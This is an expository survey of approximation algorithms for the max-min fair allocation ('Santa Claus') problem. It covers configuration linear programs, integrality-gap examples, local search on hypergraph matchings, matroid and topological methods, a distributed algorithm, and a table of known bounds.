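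Better rounding alone cannot solve the problem, because the program's optimum can be far above what any allocation of whole items achieves. Suppose that ten agents all value each of nine items at 10, and each agent also has an item of its own worth 1. Splitting the nine items equally gives each agent a value of 9, and its own item raises the total to 10. If the items must stay whole, at least one agent gets none of the nine and has only 1.

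Bezáková and Dani's other algorithm, the bottleneck matching with factor m − n + 1, finds the optimum in this example. Its guarantee for egalitarian welfare is strong when there are only slightly more items than agents, and it is exact when m = n. For power means of order between 0 and 1, however, achieving the same factor is NP-hard even when m = n, a result that Nguyen and Elbassioni attribute to Barman and colleagues. These means can be positive even when an agent gets nothing, so the best allocation need not be a matching.

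### The configuration linear program

Bansal and Sviridenko's program gives agents shares of whole bundles instead of shares of items. For a fixed T, it has a variable y(i, S) for every agent i and every bundle S that is worth at least T to i. The constraints are

- for each agent, the shares of its bundles add up to 1,
- for each item, the shares of all bundles containing it, over all agents, add up to at most 1.

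The largest T for which these constraints have a solution is an upper bound on the egalitarian optimum. In the example with ten agents, a bundle worth more than 1 must contain a valuable item. For any T above 1, the ten agents would need a total share of ten in only nine valuable items, so the constraints have no solution. The upper bound is therefore 1, which is the true optimum.

The program has exponentially many variables but only n + m constraints, so its dual has only n + m variables. These are a price z_j ≥ 0 for each item and an amount a_i for each agent, which may not exceed the price of any bundle worth T to that agent. *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus* (2026) gives the dual objective as the sum of the agents' amounts minus the sum of the item prices. If this objective can be positive, T is too high, because any mixture of sufficient bundles would cost at least the sum of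 the amounts, while all the items together cost only the sum of the prices. In the example, a price of 1 on each valuable item and 0 on the others allows an amount of 1 for each agent, so the objective is 10 − 9 = 1, which is positive.

Checking a dual solution means finding, for each agent, the lowest-priced bundle worth at least T to that agent. This is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard but easy to approximate. Rounding every value down to a multiple of εT/m lowers a bundle's value by at most εT and leaves only about m/ε possible totals up to T. An algorithm can then go through the items one at a time and record the lowest price for each total. The bundle it finds is worth at least (1 − ε)T, and its price is no higher than that of the lowest-priced bundle worth at least T.

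The ellipsoid method can solve a linear program with exponentially many constraints if a routine like this one finds a violated constraint whenever one exists. It runs in polynomial time and produces a mixture of polynomially many bundles, each worth at least (1 − ε)T to its agent, where T is at least the egalitarian optimum.

### Why the program can be wrong by a factor of √n

The integrality gap of a linear program is the largest ratio between its optimum and the optimum when items must stay whole. Bansal and Sviridenko found that the configuration program's gap is at least on the order of √n. One instance that shows this has k rows of k items each, plus one item per row called its key.

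| Agents | Number | Items they value |
|---|---|---|
| Top agent | 1 | every key, at k |
| Row agents | one for each row | the key of their row at k, each item in their row at 1 |
| Blockers | k − 1 for each row | each item in their row, at k |

When items cannot be split, the top agent takes a key. The row agent who loses that key can use only the items in its row. The k − 1 blockers each need one of those items, which leaves one for the row agent, so the optimum is 1.

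The configuration program has a solution with T = k. The top agent has a share of 1/k in each key. Each row agent has a share of 1 − 1/k in its key and 1/k in the bundle containing its whole row. Each blocker has a share of 1/k in every item of its row. The shares of each key and each row item add up to 1. There are n = k² + 1 agents, so the ratio of the program's optimum to the true optimum is about √n. For k = 10 there are 101 agents, and the program's optimum is 10, while the true optimum is 1.

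The instance depends on agents valuing the same item differently, since a row item is worth 1 to its row agent and k to the blockers. With fixed item values, the gap is at most a constant.

An algorithm can still find good allocations for such instances, and bottleneck matching solves this one exactly. But a proof that compares the result only with the configuration program's optimum cannot establish a factor better than order √n. Arash Asadpour and Amin Saberi came close to that limit in 2007 with a factor of order √n × log³ n, and Barna Saha and Aravind Srinivasan later reduced it to √(n log n). In November 2026, Chen and colleagues removed the remaining logarithmic factor, which matches the gap for additive values up to a constant.

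As in the subadditive case, all three algorithms assign large items by a random matching, then give the other agents the unmatched items in their bundles. An item is large for an agent if it is worth at least T/λ, where λ is roughly the target approximation factor. Saha and Srinivasan discard items whose chance of being left unmatched is below a threshold η. Their analysis needs η to be at least of order (log n)/λ, so that no agent's bundle shrinks too much by chance, and at most of order λ/n, so that discarding items does little damage. Both bounds can hold only if λ is at least of order √(n log n).

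Chen and colleagues discard nothing and add up the loss over all agents. If the matching takes item j with probability b_j, the bundles of small items that contain j have a total share of at most 1 − b_j, as before. Let the score of each bundle of small items be the sum of b_j/(1 − b_j) over its items. If we weight each score by the bundle's share, item j contributes at most b_j to the total.

Suppose that an item counts as large from T/(128√n) upwards. The part of a bundle that the matching is expected to leave is then worth at least

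T / (1 + score/(128√n)).

This can fall below T/√n only if the score is roughly 128n or more. The weighted scores add up to at most n, because the b_j do, so bundles with scores this high have a total share of about 1/128. The chance that at least one agent draws such a bundle is therefore below one per cent for large n.

Once each agent has drawn a bundle, agents whose bundles overlap share the remaining items equally. A rounding step like the one for the assignment program then gives each shared item to a single agent, and each agent loses at most one small item in the process. With probability at least 3/4, everyone reaches the threshold for large items.

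As with submodular valuations, an older algorithm with an approximation factor of m^ε has the better guarantee unless the number of items grows faster than any power of the number of agents. Chen and colleagues still give a lower bound of 2.

### Layers of exchanges

In 2009, Chakrabarty and colleagues got around the √n limit with an algorithm that, for any fixed ε > 0, achieves a factor of m^ε, up to logarithms, in time m^(O(1/ε)). If ε shrinks as m grows, the factor falls to the order of log⁹ m, and the running time becomes m^(O(log m / log log m)). This is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows no faster than a power of log m.

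Let T be the target value for each agent and m the number of items. Dropping every value below T/(2m) removes at most half the value of a bundle worth T. After rescaling, the remaining values lie between 1 and 2m, so they fall into about log m classes within which values differ by at most a factor of 2. Any sufficient bundle gets at least about a 1/log m fraction of its value from one class. Up to a factor of about log m, it is therefore enough to give each agent either one large item or many items from a single class.

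The algorithm represents this choice with two types of artificial agent. A heavy agent needs one item from a given set. A light agent needs either one particular large item, which no other light agent wants, or N small items, where N is at least m^ε. Each original agent becomes a group with s light agents, one for each class, and s + 1 heavy agents. The group also has s tokens, each of which satisfies any one of its heavy agents, so one heavy agent is left without a token. That agent must take either a real large item or the large item of one of the light agents, and in the second case the light agent must collect N real items from its class.

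The search starts by giving each light agent its own large item and matching as many heavy agents as possible to acceptable items. Heavy agents left without an item are called terminals. An agent can release its item in two ways:

- a heavy agent releases its item when it receives another acceptable one,
- a light agent releases its item when it receives N small items.

If T is achievable, some system of such releases gives every terminal an item. This system resembles a network flow from the unassigned items to the terminals, except that N units must enter a light agent before one unit can leave, which ordinary flow algorithms cannot enforce.

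The releases form trees, with a terminal at the top and at least m^ε branches below each light agent that releases its item. A tree with too many layers of light agents would need more agents than there are. Chakrabarty and colleagues prove that h = 8/ε layers are enough if each light agent accepts a 1/(h + 1) fraction of the items it needs. Their linear program can therefore have a variable for every chain of light agents through the layers, which is why the running time has 1/ε in its exponent.

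The program also limits the flow that any single item can send towards an agent. If a light agent uses small items with share x, each item may send it at most x. This constraint rules out the false solution in the instance with keys. The blockers hold all but one of the k items in each row, so only one unassigned item can supply a row agent. That item can send at most x, but the row agent needs kx. So x = 0, no key becomes free for the top agent, and the program has no solution for T = k.

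The gap is still of order √n in a more elaborate instance, where every row item has an owner who can release it in exchange for k small items that nobody else wants. No rounding of the program's solution for this instance can be both valid and good. The algorithm instead rounds the solution at random, layer by layer from the terminals down, to an almost valid one in which some items appear twice, once on a path to a terminal and once on a path to a light agent.

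The algorithm removes these conflicts in phases. It reroutes the paths so that each terminal conflicts with at most one path into a light agent, then deletes that path. A light agent fails only if it loses a substantial part of its roughly m^ε incoming paths, and each failure deletes at most one more path. The number of failures is therefore smaller than the number of terminals by a factor of about m^ε, up to logarithms. Each failure creates at most two terminals for the next phase, so no terminals remain after h phases.

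If the program has no solution in some phase, T is above the optimum, because the phases only set agents aside and never remove items. This happens in the instance with owners, where after one phase only the top agent lacks an item and the program for the remaining agents has no solution.

The same paper gives a factor of n^ε in quasi-polynomial time for any fixed ε. If n is at least (log m)^(9/ε), the factor log⁹ m is at most n^ε. If n is smaller, the algorithm can try different estimates of how many items of each class each agent should receive, and test each combination with a matching algorithm.

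Chakrabarty and colleagues note that Bateni, Charikar and Guruswami independently found an algorithm with similar guarantees for a special case in which the configuration program also has a large integrality gap.

### Items that at most two agents want

The upper and lower bounds meet if each item has a positive value for at most two agents, even if those agents value it differently. Chakrabarty and colleagues give an algorithm with factor 2 + ε that runs in polynomial time, and prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor below 2 unless P = NP. If we draw agents as points and items as edges, allocating an item means pointing its edge towards one of its two ends.

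The algorithm starts from a solution of the configuration program for T. It gives each agent the items in which that agent has a share of 1. Suppose an agent still needs value r to reach T, and let g be the most valuable of its split items. The agent's share of g is below 1, so one of its bundles does not contain g, and the split items in that bundle are worth at least r. The agent's split items are therefore worth at least r plus the value of g.

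It is then enough to allocate the split items so that each agent gets at least half of what its split items are worth without g. The algorithm does this one loop at a time:

1. Start at any agent and leave along the edge of its most valuable unallocated item.
2. At each agent reached, leave along the edge of its most valuable unallocated item, or of the second most valuable if the walk arrived along the most valuable one.
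3. When the walk returns to an agent it has already visited, it has closed a loop. Give each agent on the loop the item by which the walk left it.
4. Remove the items on the loop and repeat.

If an agent has only one unallocated item left, that item goes to the other agent who wants it.

An agent on a loop gains one item and loses another. The gained item is worth at least as much as the lost one, unless the agent loses its most valuable remaining item and gains the second most valuable. In that case, the gained item is worth at least as much as anything the agent could lose later, so it makes up for one later loss. In total, an agent's losses exceed its gains by at most the value of g. Its gains are therefore at least half the value of its split items other than g, which is at least r/2, so everyone ends with at least T/2. The factor includes an extra ε because the algorithm solves the configuration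 program only approximately. The program's integrality gap in this case is exactly 2.

For the lower bound, Chakrabarty and colleagues reduce from a version of satisfiability in which each literal appears in one or two clauses. The instance has an agent for each literal and one for each clause, and T = 2. The items are

- for each variable, an item worth 2 to the agents for the variable and its negation,
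- for each literal in a clause, an item worth 1 to the literal's agent and the clause's agent,
- for each clause, and for each literal that appears only once, an item worth 1 that only its own agent wants.

Given a satisfying assignment, the agents of true literals take the items worth 2, the agents of false literals take two items worth 1 each, and each clause agent takes its own item and one from a true literal. The converse works as in the satisfiability reduction for three values. If every agent gets at least 2, one literal agent of each variable does not get the item worth 2 and needs both of its smaller items. The clause agents can then only use items of the other literals, which we call true. So if the formula is not satisfiable, some agent gets at most 1. Both agents who want an item value it equally, so the lower bound holds even with fixed item values.

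### Hints about the large items

In November 2026, Schieber, Shachnai and Tamir studied how much a correct hint about an optimal allocation would help in *Trusted Advice for Scheduling on Unrelated Machines*. They fix an optimal allocation and a number α between 0 and 1, and call an item large if it is worth at least an α fraction of the optimum to the agent who receives it.

If the hint specifies who receives each large item, the algorithm can achieve a factor of 1/(1 − α), which is about 1.11 for α = 0.1. It fixes these items in the assignment program and excludes every other agent-item pair worth at least an α fraction of the optimum. Each agent then loses at most one item in the rounding, and that item is worth less than an α fraction of the optimum.

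A much weaker hint is almost as useful. Suppose it is only a list of the agents who receive at least one large item, without any information about which items those are. For a target ω, the linear program gives

- each agent on the list shares that add up to 1 in items worth at least αω to it, and nothing else,
- every other agent shares worth at least ω in total, using only items worth less than αω to it.

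An optimal allocation satisfies these conditions with ω equal to its own value once each listed agent gives up all but one large item, so the largest feasible ω is at least the optimum. Rounding again takes at most one split item from each agent. A listed agent starts with either a whole large item or shares of at least two, so it keeps at least one whole large item, worth at least αω. An unlisted agent keeps at least (1 − α)ω. With α = 1/2, every agent gets at least half of the optimum.

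Schieber and colleagues give m^ε as the best known polynomial-time approximation factor without a hint, achieved by the algorithm of Chakrabarty and colleagues. A hint of one bit per agent is enough to reduce this factor to 2. Without a hint, an algorithm can try all 2^n possible hints and keep the best allocation, which takes polynomial time if the number of agents n is at most a constant times log m.

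Schieber and colleagues also prove that achieving a factor below 2 with this list remains NP-hard for α ≤ 1/2, even if the algorithm is also given the optimal value. Their construction gives every agent a large item whenever the optimum is 2, so the list contains everyone and provides no information. The reduction from 3-dimensional matching does not prove this hardness result, because a list of the agents who hold an item worth 2 would reveal the solution.

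The reduction uses a ring of agents for each variable, alternately representing the variable and its negation. Each pair of neighbours competes for an item, and these items are alternately worth 2 and 1 − ε. Each ring agent also values one outer item at 1 + ε, which a clause agent may want too. For everyone to reach 2, the agents of one literal must all take items worth 2, and the agents of the opposite literal must each take one ring item and one outer item, worth (1 − ε) + (1 + ε) = 2. A clause agent has its own item worth 1 and needs an outer item from a literal whose agents have the items worth 2. Every agent then holds an item worth more than 1, whichever literal's agents take the items worth 2 in each ring. If the formula is not satisfiable, the optimum is at most 1 + ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small.

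## Approximate solutions when each item has one fixed value

Suppose that each item has one fixed value, and each agent values it at either that amount or zero. The lower bound of 2 on the approximation factor still applies, but constant factors become possible, because an item that satisfies one agent by itself would also satisfy any other agent who values it. This rules out instances like the one with keys, in which the configuration program overestimates the optimum by a factor of about √n.

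### Big items, small items and groups

Let T be a threshold at which the configuration program has a solution, and suppose we want to give every agent items worth at least T/r. Call an item big if it is worth at least T/r and small otherwise. An agent with one big item needs nothing else, so all the small items can go to the other agents. The problem is to decide which agents get a big item.

In 2006, Bansal and Sviridenko found a way to organise this choice. A solution of the configuration program gives agents shares of big items. Any big item is as good as any other to an agent who can use both, so shifting shares around a cycle of agents and big items leaves each agent's total share unchanged. Removing all cycles leaves trees, which they cut into groups. Each group of s agents has s − 1 big items of its own, and any s − 1 of its agents can take one each. The remaining task is to choose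 one agent from each group and find enough small items for it.

Feige describes a simple version of this problem. Each group has s agents and s − 1 items worth k that only its members can use. Each agent can also use k small items worth 1 each, and each small item is useful to exactly s agents. For T = k, the configuration program has a solution that gives each agent a share of 1/s in its k small items and a total share of (s − 1)/s in big ones. Bansal and Sviridenko proved that the program's integrality gap for fixed values is at most a constant if, in systems like this one, we can always choose one agent per group and give each a constant fraction of its k small items.

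If the agents are chosen at random, then on average one chosen agent can use any given small item. But a few items may have as many as order log n / log log n chosen agents competing for them, and sharing these items worsens the approximation by a factor of that order. Bansal and Sviridenko used the Lovász local lemma to reduce the factor to order log log n / log log log n. By this lemma, there is a positive probability that none of many bad events happens if each is unlikely enough and depends on few of the others.

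Feige proved in 2008 that some constant fraction is always possible. His proof shrinks the instance in small steps rather than settling conflicts between chosen agents by coin tosses. Coin tosses would leave each agent with about half of its items on average, but two agents may want nearly the same bundle, so a single unlucky toss could take away most of an agent's items. If groups are larger than bundles, each step keeps about (log s)⁵ random agents from each group. If bundles are larger, it deletes each small item with probability ½. By the local lemma, some outcome of each step nearly preserves the fraction that the chosen agents can get. Once the groups have constant size, each item is useful to only a constant number of agents, so any choice of agents works and a matching divides the items.

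The deletion step involves exponentially many bad events, so the proof gave no efficient way to find the allocation. Bernhard Haeupler, Barna Saha and Aravind Srinivasan found one in 2010. Their algorithm was the first to achieve a constant factor in polynomial time, but the constant was large and nobody had calculated it.

### Matchings in a hypergraph

In a hypergraph, an edge may join more than two points. Here the points are the agents and the items, and an edge joins each agent to the items of each minimal bundle worth at least T/r to that agent, where minimal means that removing any item would bring the value below T/r. As in a graph, a matching is a set of edges, no two of which share a point. A matching that covers every agent therefore gives each agent a bundle worth at least T/r.

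Finding such a matching is NP-hard in general, since 3-dimensional matching is a special case. Penny Haxell proved in 1995 that one exists under the following condition. Suppose that no edge has more than d points, and that for every group C of agents, any set of items that meets all the edges of these agents contains more than

(2d − 3)(|C| − 1)

items. Then some matching covers every agent. For d = 2 the edges are ordinary agent-item pairs, and the condition is that any group of agents has at least as many acceptable items as members.

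Asadpour, Feige and Saberi, in *Santa Claus Meets Hypergraph Matchings* (2008), applied this theorem to Feige's groups. They treated each group as a single agent whose edges are all sets of k/3 small items that one of its members can use, where k is divisible by 3. Then d = k/3 + 1. If a set U of items meets all the edges of the groups in C, then U contains more than 2k/3 of the items in each member's bundle, since otherwise k/3 items outside U would form an edge. The groups in C have s|C| members in total, and each item is in at most s bundles, so U has more than 2k|C|/3 items. This exceeds (2k/3 − 1)(|C| − 1), so the matching exists. It gives one agent in each group a third of the small items in that agent's bundle.

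### One round of the local search

Asadpour and colleagues also proved a bound without forming groups, using a local search modelled on Haxell's proof. The search satisfies one more agent in each round. In this example, every agent needs a value of 2, items 1 to 8 are worth 1 each, and the big item g is worth 2.

| Agent | Can use | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, g | 1, 2 | g |
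| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 |
| C | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| D | 2, 3 | nothing | 2, 3 |

The search grows a tree from the unsatisfied agent, D:

1. D requests the bundle {2, 3}. A holds 2 and B holds 3, so their bundles block the request. A and B join the tree and must look for replacements.
2. A requests g, which is free. A takes it and releases 1 and 2, so only B's bundle still blocks D.
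3. B requests {5, 6}. C's bundle blocks this request, so C joins the tree.
4. C requests {7, 8}, which are free, and takes them. This frees 5 and 6 for B, which in turn frees 3 for D.

In an ordinary matching, a single chain of replacements is enough, but here D's request needs two replacements, and both must succeed before D can get its bundle. A new request must avoid all items already in the tree, including those in the agent's own bundle. The search always exchanges whole bundles, even though B could have kept item 4 and replaced only item 3.

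### Why the search does not get stuck

The search works for r = 4 because some agent in the tree can always make a new request. Suppose the tree contains b blocking bundles of small items and f blocking big items. It then has b + f + 1 agents, including the unsatisfied agent at its root. If none of them can make a new request, the tree already contains every big item they can use. In the configuration program, bundles with big items then account for at most f of these agents' total share of b + f + 1, so bundles of small items account for at least b + 1.

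Each of these bundles of small items is worth at least T, and less than T/r of it lies outside the tree, since otherwise its agent could request that part. An item's shares add up to at most 1, so the tree must contain small items worth more than

(b + 1)(1 − 1/r)T.

However, the small items in the tree cannot be worth that much. Requested bundles are minimal and small items are worth less than T/r, so each request for small items is worth less than 2T/r. A blocking bundle shares an item with the request it blocks, so the rest of it is worth less than T/r. Each request still in the tree has at least one blocker, so there are at most b requests for small items. In total, the small items in the tree are worth at most 3bT/r. For r = 4 this is ¾bT, which is less than the ¾(b + 1)T required.

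This argument adds up the values of the items in the tree regardless of which agent is valuing them, so it depends on each item having a fixed value. In 2008 Asadpour and colleagues counted the blocking bundles in full and obtained a factor of 5. The 2012 journal version gives a factor of 4.

To prove that the search ends, we can list how many bundles block each request in the tree, in order, with a very large number M at the end. In the example, the list is (2, M) after the first step, (1, M) after the second and (1, 1, M) after the third. Each list comes before the previous one in dictionary order, so no list repeats. With n agents there are fewer than 2ⁿ possible lists over all rounds, so the search ends, but this argument gives no polynomial time bound.

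### Estimating the optimum without finding an allocation

The local search proves that the configuration program has an integrality gap of at most 4, meaning that its optimum is at most 4 times the true optimum. A polynomial-time algorithm can solve the program to any desired accuracy, so it can also estimate the egalitarian optimum within a factor of 4 + ε. But it does not find an allocation within that factor, and in 2008 the only known method for finding one could take exponentially many steps.

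The corresponding problem for chores, in which each chore has one fixed cost and each agent can take only some of them, was one of the few other natural problems with this status. In 2011, Ola Svensson adapted the search to this problem and showed that the program estimates how small the largest burden can be within a factor of 33/17, or about 1.94. The best known algorithm for finding an allocation had a factor of 2.

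### Faster searches

Polacek and Svensson (2012), in *Quasi-Polynomial Local Search for Restricted Max-Min Fair Allocation*, made the search faster by always choosing the possible request closest to the root. Distance is the number of small-item requests along the way, which divides the tree into layers. For r = 4 + ε, the counting argument has enough slack that each new layer must contain more than ε/3 times as many blocking bundles of small items as all earlier layers together. With n agents, there are at most n such bundles, so the tree has order (log n)/ε layers. For 1,000 agents and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 210 layers. If N is the number of agents and items together, the number of steps is at most N raised to a power of order (log N)/ε, so the running time is quasi-polynomial.

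*Combinatorial Algorithm for Restricted Max-Min Fair Allocation* (Annamalai, Kalaitzis and Svensson, 2014) gave the first polynomial-time bound for this kind of search, with an approximation factor of 6 + 2√10 + ε, or about 12.3. The algorithm does not solve the configuration program, which is used only in the proof. It relies on two changes, which are easiest to see in a simpler version with a factor of 36.

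First, agents are greedy, meaning that each requests small items worth 2T/5 but will accept T/36. Many bundles usually block a request that large, so each new layer has more than 1.3 times as many blocking bundles as all earlier layers together.

Second, the algorithm uses lazy updates. It waits until the available swaps would remove at least 1 in 500 of the blocking bundles in some layer, then carries them all out together and discards the later layers.

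The number of steps can be bounded by listing, for each layer, the logarithm of the number of blocking bundles, rounded down. For a suitable base of the logarithm, every step again produces an earlier list in dictionary order, so no list repeats. Each list has O(log n) entries, each of size O(log n) and none smaller than the one before, so its entries add up to some N that is O((log n)²). Ignoring order, there are at most e^(O(√N)) ways to write N as a sum of positive whole numbers. Since √N is O(log n), the number of possible lists, and so the number of steps, is at most a fixed power of n.

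### The matroid formulation

Siu-Wing Cheng and Yuchen Mao reduced the factor to 6 + ε in 2018 by modifying this algorithm. Davies, Rothvoss and Zhang reached 4 + ε with a cleaner formulation in *A Tale of Santa Claus, Hypergraphs and Matroids* (2018). *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus* lists their factor as 6, but the current version of their paper proves 4 + ε.

Davies and colleagues use the fact that the sets of agents who can all receive a big item at the same time form a matroid. If as many agents as possible receive one, the possible sets of remaining agents are the largest independent sets, or bases, of a second matroid. For example, if A and B can use the only big item and C cannot, the remaining agents are either {A, C} or {B, C}. The problem is then to choose a basis of the second matroid and divide the small items among its agents. They solve this problem approximately for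 any matroid in which an algorithm can quickly test whether a set is independent.

Their linear program is much smaller than the configuration program, with one variable for each agent-item pair. Let x_i be agent i's total share of big items. The program requires that

- agent i's shares of small items are worth at least (1 − x_i)T,
- agent i's share of any one small item is at most 1 − x_i,
- the shares of each item add up to at most 1.

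The second condition rules out the false solution from the earlier example with ten agents, nine items worth 10 and one private item worth 1 for each agent. At T = 10, an agent with a share x_i of the big items needs small items worth 10(1 − x_i), but its private item provides at most 1 − x_i. All ten agents would therefore need x_i = 1, but there are only nine big items.

The algorithm again builds a tree of requests and blocking bundles. When a blocked agent needs a replacement, the search can also exchange the agent itself, by giving a big item to an agent in the basis and small items to another agent instead. Agents request only slightly more than they settle for. If small items are worth at most δT and agents settle for about αT, the items in the tree are worth at most about (2α + δ)T per agent, and a search that is stuck requires at least (1 − α)T per agent. The search therefore continues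 as long as

3α + δ < 1.

Each agent in the basis thus gets small items worth nearly (1 − δ)T/3 in total, and every other agent gets a big item worth more than δT. The two amounts are equal at δ = ¼, which gives the factor 4 + ε. If every item is worth either T or a tiny fraction of T, the big items are worth T even when δ is close to 0, so the factor approaches 3.

Cheng and Mao (2019), in *Restricted Max-Min Allocation*, also gave a polynomial-time algorithm with factor 4 + ε. As of September 2026, this was still the best known factor for finding an allocation.

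### Topological proofs

Later proofs improved the bound on the integrality gap without giving a polynomial-time algorithm. Jansen and Rohwedder (*A note on the integrality gap of the configuration LP*, 2018) and Cheng and Mao (*Integrality Gap of the Configuration LP for the Restricted Max-Min Fair Allocation*, 2018) independently lowered it to 3.833 by refining the analysis of the local search. Cheng and Mao (2019) then lowered it to 3.808.

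*Improved Integrality Gap in Max-Min Allocation* (Haxell and Szabó, 2022) replaces the tree with a topological argument and reaches a bound of 3.534. Its conflict graph has a point for each pair of an agent and a minimal bundle worth at least T/r to that agent. Two points are joined if they belong to different agents and their bundles share an item. An allocation that gives everyone at least T/r corresponds to choosing one point per agent with no two joined.

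The sets of bundles without conflicts define a geometric shape. It has a point for each bundle, a line between every two bundles that do not conflict, a filled triangle for every three with no conflicts among them, a solid tetrahedron for every four, and so on. A number η measures how free of holes this shape is. It is at least 1 if the shape is not empty, at least 2 if the shape is also connected, and higher if it also has no higher-dimensional holes.

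For two agents, a suitable allocation exists if each has a bundle and the shape is connected. Some path then leads from a bundle of the first agent to a bundle of the second, and some line on that path joins a bundle of one agent to a bundle of the other. Those two bundles do not conflict, so they form an allocation. A theorem of Ron Aharoni extends this to any number of agents. A suitable allocation exists if, for every group Q of agents, the shape formed by their bundles has η of at least |Q|.

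A theorem of Roy Meshulam gives lower bounds on η by dismantling the conflict graph. For any two conflicting bundles, at least one of the following is true:

- Deleting the conflict between them does not raise η.
- Removing both bundles and every bundle that conflicts with either lowers η by at least 1.

The second operation is called an explosion, and η is at least the number of explosions possible in the proof. If at any point some bundle has no conflicts left, η is infinite and the proof for the group Q is complete.

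Leaving big items aside, suppose the items in the two exploded bundles are never worth more than c × T/r. Once no bundles remain, every set of items worth T to an agent in Q has more than (1 − 1/r)T of its value in exploded items. By the same counting of shares as before, the exploded items are worth more than |Q|(1 − 1/r)T in total. If c/r ≤ 1 − 1/r, there must then have been at least |Q| explosions, so r = c + 1 is enough.

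Two overlapping two-item bundles together contain three small items, each worth less than T/r, which gives c = 3 and the old bound of 4. If at least one of the bundles has three or more items, the two together are worth at most 5/2 × T/r. Haxell and Szabó carry out the explosions that use up less value first, and combine counts from four stages of the process to get a bound below 4.

*Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus*, by Kimon Boehmer and Chien-Chung Huang, lowered the bound again in 2026. Their proof stops before the explosions that use up the most value per unit of η. At that point every remaining bundle has exactly two items, so the bundles are the edges of an ordinary graph whose points are items. A theorem of Aharoni, Eli Berger and Meshulam implies that η for the remaining bundles is at least half the smallest total weight we can put on the items so that each bundle has a weight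 of at least 1. The process up to that point uses up at most 5/2 × T/r of value per unit of η, which gives a bound of 3.5. Combining this with one of Haxell and Szabó's counts from an earlier stage, and raising the values of some exploded items in the calculation, gives 17/5 = 3.4.

### How much the program can overestimate

An example that Feige uses to limit the fraction in the group problem shows that the integrality gap for fixed values is at least 2. The example has ten groups of nine agents. Each group has eight big items worth 9 that only its members can use, and all other items are small and worth 1. Each agent in the first group can use nine small items that no one else in that group can use, and has a different one of the other nine groups as its companion group. Each member of the companion group can use eight of that agent's nine small items, with each member leaving out a different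 one, plus one small item of its own.

The configuration program has a solution for T = 9, which gives every agent a total share of 8/9 in big items and 1/9 in its bundle of nine small ones. Exactly nine agents can use each shared small item. If items must stay whole, some agent in the first group and some agent in its companion group get no big item. These two can use only ten small items between them, so one of them gets at most 5. Some allocation gives everyone at least 5, so the ratio is 9/5. With groups of k agents and bundles of k items, the program's optimum is at least k and the true optimum is at most (k + 1)/2, so the ratio tends to 2 as k grows.

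Boehmer and Huang credit the lower bound of 2 on the gap to *On (1, ε)-Restricted Max-Min Fair Allocation Problem* (Chan, Tang and Wu, 2016). That paper proves that the gap is at most 3 when items have only two possible values, and Haxell and Szabó show that it is below 3 in most of these cases. Boehmer shows that the gap is between 1 + 1/72 and 1.5 if every agent can use every item.

### A distributed algorithm

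In a distributed version of the problem, every agent and every item is a computer, and no computer knows the whole instance. Each agent is linked to the items it can use. In each round, a computer can send a message of O(log n) bits along each of its links, where n is the total number of agents and items.

*Distributed Santa Claus via Global Rounding* (De Vos, Wennmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithm for this setting. The algorithm achieves a factor of order log n / log log n in about √n + D rounds, where D is the largest distance between two computers in the network. It solves the linear program of Davies and colleagues, whose variables correspond to the links of the network. It then follows Bansal and Sviridenko's original method, turning the shares of big items into trees and choosing one agent from each tree at random to receive small items. The hardest part is removing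 cycles from the shares, because a cycle may run through most of the network. The algorithm therefore looks for many short, separate cycles and shifts shares around all of them at once.

They also prove that about √n + D rounds are necessary for any finite approximation factor, because an algorithm that achieves one must distinguish an optimum of 0 from an optimum of 1. Fast distributed algorithms find nearly optimal matchings by looking for short augmenting paths, but the following example shows why this approach fails here.

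Suppose there are 100 agents and 100 items worth 1 each. Agent 1 can use only item 1, and every other agent i can use items i − 1 and i. If each agent from 2 to 100 holds the first of its two items, agent 1 has nothing and item 100 is free. To raise the smallest value, agent 1 must get item 1 and each of the other 99 agents must move to its second item. The original allocation matches 99 per cent of the agents to an item, but its egalitarian welfare is 0.

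The sequential algorithms of Annamalai and colleagues, Davies and colleagues, and Cheng and Mao face the same obstacle because they rely on chains of exchanges that may be long. De Vos and colleagues consider it unclear whether the method based on the local lemma would work in a distributed setting. They also leave open whether an algorithm that avoids augmenting paths could do better than log n / log log n.

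### Bounds so far

The table lists upper bounds on the configuration program's integrality gap and shows whether a polynomial-time algorithm finds a matching allocation. It omits the small ε in the algorithms' approximation factors.

| Year | Source | Factor | Allocation in polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Bansal and Sviridenko | order log log n / log log log n | yes |
| 2008 | Feige | an unspecified constant | yes, since 2010 |
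| 2008 | Asadpour and colleagues | 5, later 4 | not by their search |
| 2012 | Polacek and Svensson | 4 | no, quasi-polynomial time |
| 2014 | Annamalai and colleagues | 12.3 | yes |
| 2018 | Davies and colleagues | 4 | yes |
| 2018 | Jansen and Rohwedder, Cheng and Mao | 3.833 | no |
| 2019 | Cheng and Mao | 4 | yes |
| 2019 | Cheng and Mao | 3.808 | no |
| 2022 | Haxell and Szabó | 3.534 | no |
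| 2026 | *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus* | 3.4 | no |

Finding an allocation within a factor below 2 of the optimum is NP-hard, and so is estimating the optimum that closely, as Feige points out. The best possible polynomial-time factor is therefore between 2 and 4 for finding an allocation and between 2 and 3.4 for estimating the optimum. The program's integrality gap is also between 2 and 3.4, so a better analysis of the program could lower the estimation factor to as little as 2.
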